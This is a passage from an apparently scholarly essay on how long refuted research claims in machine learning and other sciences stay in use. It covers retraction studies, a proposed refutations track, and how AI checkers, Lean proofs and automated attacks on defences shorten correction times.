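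As a rule of thumb, they suggest that one or two failures are enough when the methods are identical, and that one is usually enough when somebody reanalyses the same data. Replications with new data need at least two failures, often more. One is usually enough for tests of whether a different cause produces the same effect. They set no minimum number of approving citations, since a single citation by a government can matter if it changes policy.

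Requiring both conditions is sensible because it leaves out errors that everyone has forgotten. The proposal also doesn't depend on an editor's decision, which should make it useful for machine learning. However, the replications must appear in a journal that follows a particular code of publishing ethics. Read literally, this requirement would exclude conference papers, preprints and blog posts, which contain most of the refutations in machine learning.

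The first condition also treats a claim that nobody can test like one that has failed a test, so a claim about a retired closed model could qualify even if it was true. One failure for a different cause also seems too low a threshold, because it may only mean that the different cause doesn't produce the effect.

The label applies to a whole article, which weakens one of the proposal's own examples, the 2006 fisheries paper. Treves and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of that paper's citations were uncritical and did not mention the rebuttals. But Branch found that most citing papers did not mention the disputed projection, and under the proposal's own guidelines citations of other parts of a paper matter less. The other example, a 1999 study of shooting coyotes from aircraft to protect sheep, is stronger because a US government agency still cites it with approval. Treves and colleagues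 report 25 citations of that study since the first rebuttal but do not classify them.

A label also doesn't show how long a claim stayed in use. To measure that, a coder would need the dates of the refutation and of every later approving citation.

### Measuring uptake in machine learning

Machine learning researchers often use a method through a software library without citing the paper behind it. A measure of uptake should therefore record what people do with a claim as well as what they write about it:

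| Record | Sign that people have stopped relying on the claim | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in new papers | Authors drop the refuted score as a baseline or measure it again | They may keep a broken defence as a test for new attacks |
| Software libraries | Maintainers remove the method, change a default setting or add a warning | They may remove it only because it is hard to maintain |
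| Text of new papers | Authors state the narrower claim or cite the refutation | They may cite the refutation without changing their method |
| Results built on the claim | Authors recalculate them | They may do so privately and publish nothing |

The coder has to track reliance on the refuted claim separately from use of the method. Most people who train models with Adam don't rely on the 2014 convergence theorem, so Adam's popularity doesn't show that they missed the refutation. The coder would instead count papers that cite the theorem as a guarantee. For guided backpropagation, the coder would look for papers that present its maps as explanations without comparing them with maps from a network with random weights.

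The approach Shi and colleagues used for Wikipedia would also work for software. For each library that includes the refuted method, the measured time starts at the refutation or when the maintainers add the method, whichever is later, and ends when they remove it or warn users about it. Version histories usually date these changes. A library is censored if its maintainers have neither removed the method nor warned users by the end of the study.

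Methods also go out of fashion without being refuted, so the study needs a comparison group, as in Cor and Sood's work. Suppose 40 papers used a method as a baseline in the year before its refutation and 10 did two years later. If similar unrefuted methods fell from 40 papers to 20 over the same period, fashion alone would explain the drop to 20, and the refutation would account for at most the further drop to 10.

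Some uses can be tracked individually. As of July 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had rechecked the studies built on the best-of-n formula. Each of those studies would enter the data as a censored record of about 18 months, counted from the correction in January 2024.

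## Features of a field that speed up or slow down correction

Before a refutation becomes public, somebody has to start a test, finish it and publish the result. Different features of a field lengthen each part of this delay:

| Part of the delay | Begins when | Ends when | Features that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The claim becomes public | A critic starts the test that refutes it | Number of capable testers, rewards for refuting, prominence of the claim |
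| Testing | The critic starts the test | The critic has a convincing result | Access to code, data and models, cost, precise wording, an agreed criterion of failure |
| Publishing | The critic has a convincing result | The result becomes public | Venues for critical work, fear of conflict, authors' power to resist |

The parts can differ greatly in length. The attack on the honeypot defence, for example, took two and a half hours after a wait of about 17 months. The parts also affect one another, because a researcher who expects an expensive test or a hostile reception may never start. To an outside observer, this looks like a long wait, so the table lists each feature under the part it affects most directly.

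The largest studies of these features use retraction dates, mostly from outside machine learning. Those dates can fall years after the first public criticism.

### Waiting for somebody to test

A field with few people who can test its claims can check only a small share of them, even if each test is easy. Suppose 30 people know how to test a certain kind of claim, each tests four a year, and the field publishes 1,200 such claims a year. They can test at most a tenth of the new claims. If the number of claims doubles and the number of testers stays the same, they can test at most a twentieth.

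In machine learning, the number of claims has probably grown faster than the number of people able to test them. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than ten years, and that the number of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly. Reviewers and testers are not the same group, but they need similar skills. Teaching can add testers. According to NeurIPS, a course at the University of Amsterdam built its whole curriculum around reproducing published papers. When there are more claims per tester, claims wait longer on average to be tested, but without a count of the testers in each subfield nobody can say how much of any particular lag this explains.

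Rewards affect how many of the people who could test a claim choose to do so. In security research, a successful attack is a new result that the attacker can publish. A failed replication rarely counts as one, so the organisers of the reproducibility challenge spent years finding better places to publish such work. They began with a specialist journal, ReScience, and moved to the better-known TMLR in 2023. The evidence that poor rewards discourage testing comes mostly from people who organise or write critical work. Their accounts are believable, and Keller Jordan's decision not to write up the fault in the Sophia comparison is one example, but they don't show how many tests were never done.

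A famous claim should be corrected sooner, since more readers might notice a mistake and refuting it brings more credit. There is surprisingly little direct evidence for this. The weak link between impact factor and retraction time, described earlier, doesn't settle the question because Steen and colleagues studied only retracted papers.

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* is about what happens after a retraction, rather than how soon a retraction comes. The paper tests a prediction from a simulation in which people pass on news through a social network. People in the simulation hear about a retraction only after they have heard the false claim, because the news would not interest them otherwise. News of a retraction therefore spreads best when many people already believe the claim, so a late retraction in the simulation corrects more people than an early one.

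The paper's citation data support the main prediction, since highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction. Their retractions also got more attention online. The number of years between publication and retraction had no significant effect on that attention. These results suggest that prominence speeds up the uptake of corrections, at least for retracted papers, but they don't show whether anyone finds errors in prominent papers sooner.

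### Running the test

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, provide some of the best evidence on access to code and data. They took 30 of the most cited experimental AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, and set aside eight that needed new data or special hardware. They then spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22.

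| Materials available | Papers | Reproduced at least partly | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 6 (86%) | 42% to nearly 100% |
| Data only | 15 | 5 (33%) | 12% to 62% |

If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive. It agrees with the tests by AI agents described earlier, in which success also fell when authors had released less. "At least partly" reproduced is also a lenient standard. One paper met it although the team had finished only one of its ten experiments.

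The study recorded how long the team spent on each paper, up to a limit of 40 hours. The median was 25 hours for papers with code and 40 for papers without it. The team sometimes stopped when part of the code was missing and recorded some abandoned attempts as 40 hours, so these medians don't measure time to success. The original Doc2Vec paper had no code, and the team got no result from it within the limit. They finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers.

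Badly documented data hindered reproduction more than badly documented code. In five papers the data set available online did not match the one described, and four papers did not explain how the data was divided for training and testing. None of the papers with either problem could be reproduced. Readers can often work out the method from imperfect code, but they can't tell from a paper which photographs were left out of the data set.

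Access has improved since then. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of experimental AI papers using open data sets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. It also projects that reproducibility improved. The projection applies the 86% and 33% reproduction rates that Gundersen and colleagues found in 22 older papers to each year's papers, and nobody retested the newer ones.

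Cost slows correction most when it exceeds what a volunteer can spend. A critic can repeat a small experiment over a weekend, but someone who doubts a claim about training a very large language model may have no way to test it. By the estimate given earlier, completely reproducing a typical ICML talk paper costs about $8,900, which is more than most students can afford. Critics can reduce the cost by testing only the experiment that matters most to the claim.

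A precisely worded claim is faster to test because critics don't have to work out what would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of the inner workings of small language models, recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. If researchers say in advance that a component must account for 80% of a behaviour and it accounts for 60%, the claim has failed, and they can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper reports that three of its most useful results came from thresholds that made a failure unmistakable. This evidence comes from one project, which did not compare its work with a version done without thresholds.

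### Making the result public

Critics in many sciences have trouble publishing a finished critique. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the rules of 330 leading journals in 22 disciplines. Of these journals, 37% offered no way to submit a critique of a published article. Where journals stated a numerical deadline, the median was 12 weeks after publication, and one form of critique had a deadline of two weeks. In a random sample of 2,066 articles from the journals that did accept critiques, only 39 (1.9%) had a critique linked to them.

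Deadlines for letters discourage critics and also distort the measured lag. The letters in this sample appeared a median of 133 days after the original article, but deadlines can make correction look quicker than it is by excluding later critiques. A critic who found a fault after two years, for example, could not have sent a letter to a journal with a 12-week limit. Clinical medicine had the strictest deadlines, with a median of four weeks, but also the most critiques, which were linked to 13% of its articles. Short deadlines therefore don't prevent active criticism, though they must exclude some faults discovered late.

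In 41 of 44 replies to critiques, authors maintained that their original conclusions were unchanged, and only two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. The authors were not necessarily being stubborn, because some critiques may have been wrong. Most critiques disputed an interpretation, and 51 contained no new data or analysis, which made them easier to disagree with.

Senior researchers may have more power to resist correction. *Falsified papers in high-impact journals were slow to retract* (2008) examined 63 articles that 14 leading journals had retracted over allegations of falsification. The median time to retraction was 79 months when the allegations involved a senior researcher and 22 months when they involved junior ones. Only 25 authors were implicated in the 63 articles, so many of the lags are not independent. If a senior researcher had published false results for ten years,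 the exposure of one paper could have led journals to retract them all. The study partly addressed this by also measuring the time from each author's first fraudulent paper to the first retraction, which again differed clearly by rank.

The difference is large enough to take seriously, but its cause is uncertain. Senior researchers may be able to delay an investigation, or colleagues may hesitate to accuse them. Or perhaps nobody checks their work closely, in which case seniority lengthens the wait for a test but has little effect on publishing. The study covers deliberate falsification in a small number of journals, so its findings may not apply to honest mistakes in machine learning.

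Three other studies show how long formal action can take once somebody has raised a concern:

- *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* describes the case of the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Critics raised concerns in 2000, but public confirmation of the fraud came only in 2012.
- *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* followed almost 900 papers that its researchers had reported to publishers. Over a median of more than three years, the publishers reached a decision on less than a third, and they resolved only 13% within a year.
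- *Concern noted* studied expressions of concern, which are notices that warn readers about a paper without retracting it. For 62 papers that journals later retracted, the mean time from publication to retraction was 1,775 days, of which 299 came after the notice.

The last result makes the official process look quick, but it leaves out the three-quarters of papers that had a notice but had not been retracted by the end of the study. Editors have already taken a complaint seriously by the time they issue a notice, whereas the women's health study measured time from the first complaint.

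Machine learning avoids much of this delay because critics can make a preprint public the day they submit it, without anyone's permission. But they may still fear the consequences. Schaeffer and colleagues say from experience that junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous laboratory's work may face unfair criticism and start to doubt themselves. This evidence is anecdotal, and better evidence would be hard to get because critics who stay silent leave no record.

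### Retraction times by field and journal

Joëts and Mignon compared far more cases than any of these studies. Their sample has 25,480 retracted articles from 24 subject areas, with about 11% in computer science and related subjects. The mean time to retraction was 1,045 days. A quarter were retracted within 285 days, and the slowest retraction took 81 years.

They used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much each feature multiplies the expected time to retraction:

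| Feature | Change in expected time to retraction |
|---|---|
| Problems with the data | 51% longer |
| Investigation by the journal or publisher | 16% longer |
| Plagiarism or duplicate publication | 13% longer |
| Problems with the results | 4% longer |
| Each later year of publication | 7% shorter |
| Predatory publisher, meaning one with little or no real peer review | 24% shorter |
| Subscription journal | 29% shorter |

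The baseline for all three kinds of problem is papers withdrawn without a more specific reason. Data problems delay retraction much more than plagiarism does, which fits the idea that harder tests slow correction. An editor can detect plagiarism by comparing two texts, but has to obtain and examine the original records to detect invented data. However, researchers who invent data have more reason to obstruct an investigation.

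Some of the other effects are doubtful. The truncation described earlier would make later papers seem to be retracted sooner even if journals had not changed. Joëts and Mignon also classed only 841 articles, about 3%, as coming from subscription journals, which is implausibly few for a sample going back to 1923. That variable may record something else, perhaps whether the retraction notice was free to read.

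One study of retractions found no significant differences between fields in its full sample, but this is weak evidence that the field doesn't matter. The study compared every field with geography, which supplied roughly five articles (about 0.02% of the sample), too few for a precise comparison. In the study's simulations, the time needed to retract half of the flawed papers ranged from 834 days in interdisciplinary research to 2,204 days in the humanities and social sciences.

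Those simulations were meant to show which editorial policies would speed up retraction. They describe the number of flawed papers still unretracted after t days as

Z(t) = K + (Z₀ − K)e^(−t/T)

Z₀ is the number of flawed papers at the start, T is the expected time to retraction from the statistical model, and K is the number of flawed papers that journals will never retract or will retract only very late, set at 5% of Z₀. Each policy was assumed to reduce one kind of problem by 30%. Greater data transparency worked best. In the Americas, it cut the modeled time to retract half of the flawed papers from 645 days to 570.

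This ranking follows from the effects in the table. Papers with data problems take 1.509 times as long to retract, and reducing that factor by 30% on a logarithmic scale multiplies the expected time by 1.509^(−0.3), or 0.88. The same reduction of about 12% appears in every region and field discussed. Plagiarism has a smaller effect in the table, so preventing it saves less time in the simulation. The calculation doesn't use data from any journal that introduced a data-sharing rule. Attempts to reproduce papers support the case for sharing data better than this model does.

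### The case for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences create a separate track for "Refutations and Critiques", with its own reviewing guidelines. They argue mainly that reviewers judge critical work badly under the ordinary rules, because a reviewer who never cared about the original paper will not find its refutation interesting, and one who helped write it is not neutral.

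Critiques also need different checks. Reviewers should find out whether the original authors know about the objections and have had a chance to answer. Anonymous review may be impossible if the evidence includes a public exchange with those authors. The conference could attach an accepted critique to the original paper, as a journal does with a correction. NeurIPS set a precedent for a separate track in 2021, when it created one for data sets and benchmarks because the main track gave researchers too little incentive to work on them.

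Schaeffer and colleagues anticipate the objection to their proposal that good critiques already get into the main track, where the re-evaluation of reinforcement learning by Agarwal and colleagues won an award. They reply that this route is harder than it should be. Neither side has the acceptance rates for critiques and for other papers of similar quality, which would settle the question.

Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, perhaps including organised campaigns against well-known authors. The proposed rules would require a critique to address a central claim, be constructive and avoid discussing the people involved. The original authors could publish a response. The last objection is that refutations can be wrong, as the first version of the attack on the 2024 ensemble defence partly was. The proposed safeguard is strict review, with several rounds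 of discussion between reviewers and authors.

These safeguards would make the track slower, but they need not delay disclosure, since critics could still post a preprint first. The track would probably shorten the wait before a claim is tested, because critical work would count towards researchers' careers. But the proposal would favour critiques of influential papers, so it would do little for claims that few people have noticed. Several of its advocates write critiques and therefore have an interest in the outcome.

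A panel described in NeurIPS's *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* discussed the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues. The track NeurIPS opened in 2026 is narrower. Its papers must focus mainly on reproducibility, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted papers that accept a result but dispute what it means. NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment, and accepted papers are part of TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's.

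The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers. In two cases, a pair of papers retests the same original, so the number of claims retested is smaller than it seems. The large conferences receive tens of thousands of submissions a year, so a track of this size can't noticeably change the average wait for a claim to be confirmed or refuted. But it can change what individual researchers gain from critical work. Schaeffer and colleagues included a sample critique with their proposal to show what a submission might look like. Their critique of min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word, is on the list and won an Outstanding Paper Award.

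### Why defences are easier to refute than explanations

In the cases described earlier, critics usually refuted defences outright, often within months. They mostly qualified interpretability claims rather than refuting them, and tended to take longer. The lags overlap considerably, and neither set of cases is representative, but the difference in outcome is what one would expect if the two fields differ in how clearly they define failure.

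A claim that a defence is secure covers every attack of a stated kind. If the defence's developers claim that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer, one counterexample proves them wrong. If they claim 60% accuracy under attack, a critic needs an attack that reliably pushes accuracy lower. Either way, the critic can hand over the altered pictures or the attack code, and the developers can check that the attack works without having to agree with the critic about anything else.

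An explanation of a model's behaviour seldom has such a boundary. Suppose researchers claim that a feature represents refusal because it is active when a chatbot declines a request. A critic then shows that it doesn't behave this way on ordinary web pages. The researchers can reply that it represents refusal in conversations. If it also fails in some conversations, they can say that it is one of several features involved. Each new version may be true, and the critic never has a result that refutes the whole idea.

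Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a similar real case, in which a refusal feature found in chat data failed to carry over to web text. They list several reasons why claims of this kind are hard to refute. Changing a feature often affects other behaviour, so its role is unclear. The same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one does.

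Two explanations can fit the same data. If every doctor in a set of sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers can't determine which from those sentences alone. The difference matters if a translation system relies on the neuron to choose masculine words, because the system is biased if the neuron represents "doctor" but may be working correctly if it represents "male". To find out, a critic has to find sentences about doctors who are not men or men who are not doctors.

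As in interpretability, developers of a broken defence can switch to a weaker claim, for example that it only makes attacks more difficult. This is harder to do if they described the attacker's powers in advance, as researchers on image classifiers usually do. Researchers often don't set such limits for language-model defences, so disputes about them are harder to settle. Some interpretability claims, however, include a definite prediction. Researchers tested the claim about causal tracing, for example, within a year.

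A clear criterion also can't help until somebody has thought of it. The random-weights test came almost four years after guided backpropagation.

### Do defences just attract more testers?

Defences might fall sooner simply because more people attack them. The rate at which critics refute surviving claims can be written as

rate of refutation = rate of testing × chance that a test refutes the claim

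If critics refute defences at four times the rate at which they refute interpretability claims, they could be testing defences four times as often, or each test of a defence could be four times as likely to refute it. A list of refutations alone can't show which explanation is right, as with the busy and quiet fields described earlier.

The period after the first test is more informative, because it excludes the wait for a tester. The dispute over attention weights was still going four and a half years after the first test, and more testers would not have settled the disagreement about what counts as an explanation. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen image defences, the developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. By contrast, 41 of the 44 replies to journal critiques studied by Hardwicke and colleagues insisted that the original conclusions stood. The comparison is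 rough, since those critiques came mainly from medicine and mostly disputed interpretations, but it suggests that authors concede more readily when they can check the failure themselves.

The number of testers also seems less uneven than the rival explanation requires. A handful of researchers wrote most of the well-known attacks on image defences, and interpretability has volunteers too. Judging by their titles, at least four of the 16 papers in the 2026 reproducibility track retest interpretability work, and one retests a defence. This is weak evidence at best, because researchers who break a defence can publish the attack as ordinary research instead of in a reproducibility track.

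There is still good reason to think that the number of testers matters. Defences have attracted contests with hundreds of participants and bounties of thousands of dollars, and none of the interpretability claims described earlier had anything similar. But a bounty needs a rule for deciding who has won. Anthropic could offer money for a universal jailbreak because it had defined exactly what would count as one. It would be much harder to define what counts as showing that a feature does not "really" represent refusal. The clearer criterion may therefore partly explain the larger number of testers.

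To separate the two explanations, researchers could pick claims at random from both fields and give equally skilled testers the same number of hours on each. If defences still failed more often, the number of testers could not be the reason. The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as failure for an interpretability claim.

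## What automated checking does to the lag

An AI system can test claims that no volunteer has tested yet, and can check each one equally carefully. This shortens the waiting and testing parts of the delay more than the third part, publishing. It helps most when somebody can confirm the result quickly, as with a wrong equation or a working attack, and least when experts have to weigh competing arguments.

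### Errors in published papers

In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues reported the results of running their automated checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. The checker used the language model GPT-5 to search each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty derivations and numbers that contradict a table. A second pass removed false alarms and marked any mistake that might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

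| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flagged mistakes per paper | 4.66 |
| Papers with at least one flagged mistake | 99.2% |
| Papers with a possibly substantive mistake | 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS, 36.0% at TMLR |
| Flags that people confirmed | 263 of 316 (83.2%) |
| Deliberately planted mistakes that the checker found | 60% of 90 |

If the last two rates held for every paper, the checker would have found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper and missed another 2.6. These estimates are rough because the researchers checked the 316 flags themselves, in 60 papers they had picked because each had a possibly substantive flag, and planted the 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. Most mistakes were minor. Even in the 60 selected papers, people judged only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive.

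When an automated check finds an error that nobody had noticed before, the lag ends that day and equals the age of the paper. For example, a 2018 ICLR paper gave the size of a data set as 30 million pairs, about a hundred times too many. If the checker was the first to notice, the mistake had stood for more than seven years. The ICLR sample runs evenly from 2018 to 2025 and the NeurIPS sample from 2021 to 2025, so the average lag would be about four years for ICLR and two for NeurIPS. That difference comes from the years sampled and doesn't show that NeurIPS corrects its errors twice as fast, since the same checker read both sets of papers in the same study.

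The study also gives the conference, year and topic of its examples, but it paraphrases their text and hides the name of the data set. Someone who reads the 2018 paper today still gets no warning, so if the lag is measured until public criticism of that paper, it is still growing even though the problem has been detected.

For comparing papers, though, a single checker has an advantage over a list of refutations, because it checks famous and obscure papers equally closely. Flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Truncation can't explain this rise, and longer appendices can't fully explain it, because it remained when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

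GPT-5 was instructed not to comment on experimental design, so it would not have flagged the settings of the optimizer that Sophia was compared with.

### Errors that checkers miss

Automated checkers do worse on harder tests. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to alter ICML 2025 papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 flawed versions. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain a serious error. GPT-5 did best, but its top ten guesses included the altered passage only 39.1% of the time, and its top three only 19.2%.

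The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026 and gave them to two open-weight models that are much weaker than today's best. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's statements. These rates are a poor guide to current models, but the near doubling suggests that an AI-written review does not replace a dedicated search for errors. A conference that adds such reviews may shorten its lags less than it expects.

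Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, mapped 257 papers as networks of claims, evidence and methods, then inserted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Review systems noticed fewer of the contradictions that were further from the main claim. This pattern favors the claims people rely on most, but a main claim can also fail because of a small detail. For example, a badly chosen setting for a rival method would appear among the experimental details, far from the claim of improvement.

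Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. People who read 50 of the planted contradictions judged that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences.

### Mathematical proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an internal AI model. The next day it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

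The one-day lag describes only the three papers that failed at once. All three failed because of the same mistake, so they count as one lag. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers do not imply an error rate of 0.4%, because the other 719 had been public for only a day.

Later checks of OpenAI's work found more errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one step proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious. The system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. The main conclusions still held after revision, so most of the mistakes would probably count as minor corrections under the coding rule given earlier.

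None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. It would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign, as well as the false step in the 2014 convergence proof for Adam.

Until recently, this kind of check took so much work that hardly anyone could do it. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The journal's referees could say only that they were 99% certain of it, and Hales and others did not finish a computer-checked version until 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that this version took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's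 Last Theorem in 11 days.

An even faster confirmation followed in November, with a calendar lag of one day from publication. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had written the proof with the language model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history by a psychiatrist who uses Lean, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers within a day, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library then certified it.

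### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker settles whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, which would expose the mistake. A more dangerous mistake produces a statement that is provable but weaker than the intended one.

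The code may also leave out the main result. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Still, anyone who recorded "checked in Lean" as confirmation of each paper's main claim would be wrong about 13% of the time, even if all the code was correct.

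Checking a statement can be slow when its definitions are new. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system. As of 12 November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because people had added its definition to Lean's library years earlier.

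The Yang–Mills proof took longer to confirm. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The lag was between six days and five weeks. The claim has to be copied exactly because the proof covers only half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

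The committee also complained about attribution, which a proof checker could not have assessed. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

A failed attempt to formalise a proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. Fukui submitted a paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it probably contained a hidden mistake and suggested formalising it. After months of work with AI coding agents, Fukui found a step that the manuscript had not proved. This refutes the claim that the paper proves the result, but the result itself may still be true, so the two claims need separate records.

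Authors can now check a proof formally before anyone else sees the paper. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model. Errors that authors remove this way never enter the data on lags, and the errors that remain in published proofs may be harder ones that take longer to find. A new proof without formal code still has to wait for a specialist, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) when it released attempts at ten research problems in February.

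### Cryptography and defences

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the bits cuts the work by far more than half. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). It probably helped that nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users had to switch.

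The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack on HAWK in 60 hours. Unlike the honeypot defence, HAWK had already been examined by others, so the model shortened the time needed to test it.

The 60 hours are how long a successful attempt took. Willison (2026) notes that the work used $100,000 worth of computing. He also points out that OpenAI, in a similar announcement, said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical problems that its model solved, but not how many others it had spent as much on without success. Those failures are censored records, and leaving them out makes AI testing look faster and cheaper than it is.

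The main test of automated attacks on defences against altered pictures is *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025). AI agents received the paper and code for each defence and had to write an attack. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. Another agent broke 75% of 24 simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably score far higher.

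While preparing the test, the researchers found 211 suitably varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code running for only 46 of them. Many of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. An agent may keep working on such problems for longer than a person would, but however good it is at attacking, it can't test a defence if essential parts are missing.

Automated attacks could also remove a delay caused by how researchers publish. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers seldom regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at once. A defence may therefore go unrefuted until somebody has collected enough others to fill a paper. An agent could attack each new defence in the week it appears, and researchers could easily check whether the attack worked by running the classifier on the altered pictures.

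### Judging safety research

AI tools have been much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals and compared the answers with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans; guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten percentage points either way, so that score was barely distinguishable from guessing.

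In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun in which three newer models did no better. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Very similar models were solving research problems in mathematics at the time, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A proof either passes the kernel or doesn't, but the only standard for a proposal is expert opinion, and experts often disagree.

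A weak score at choosing between proposals does not prove that a model is weak at refuting published claims, which is a different task. Still, many disputes in interpretability have also depended on judgement, such as whether attention weights count as an explanation. A model can run a missing control experiment overnight, but this mainly helps with claims that make a definite prediction, like the one about causal tracing.

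Automated checking shortens the lag most for claims that are stated exactly and can be checked decisively with little effort. Formal proofs benefit most, followed by cryptographic schemes and defences with a defined attacker. Mistakes in formulas and tables come next, because a person usually has to confirm each one. The lag shortens less for experimental claims, because automated tests of them are often inconclusive, as in the ICML 2026 challenge.

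### The work that false alarms create

A person has to review every flag that an imperfect checker raises. At 4.66 flags per paper, the 2,500 papers that Bianchi and colleagues examined would have about 11,650 flags. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would take more than 1,900 hours, or roughly a year for one person. About a sixth of that time would be spent on false alarms.

A less accurate checker makes more work for the reader. In the test by Xi and colleagues, someone who read all ten of GPT-5's suggestions for every paper would read about 26 passages for each planted error found. Reading only the top three would reduce this to about 16 but miss half of the errors in the full list.

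The same problem affects AI-written proofs that have no formal version. Nie and colleagues calculate how many proofs an expert must read for each valid one that gets through a filter:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

Here p is the share of proofs that are valid, r is the share of invalid proofs that the filter rejects, and m is the share of valid proofs that it rejects by mistake. Suppose p and m are both 5%. On a set of research problems, a filter that took a vote among repeated AI judgements rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs, so an expert would read about 13.8 proofs for each valid one. Proposing errors and then checking them raised the rejection rate to 58.0%, which would reduce the reading to 9.4 proofs. Further training raised the rate to 62.3%, which would reduce it to 8.5.

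These filters used deliberately weak models, and stronger ones should do better. However, the researchers set the cut-off using the same proofs they tested the filters on, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the filters work. A stricter filter would save the experts more time but reject more valid proofs, and a valid proof that nobody reads can go unconfirmed for years.
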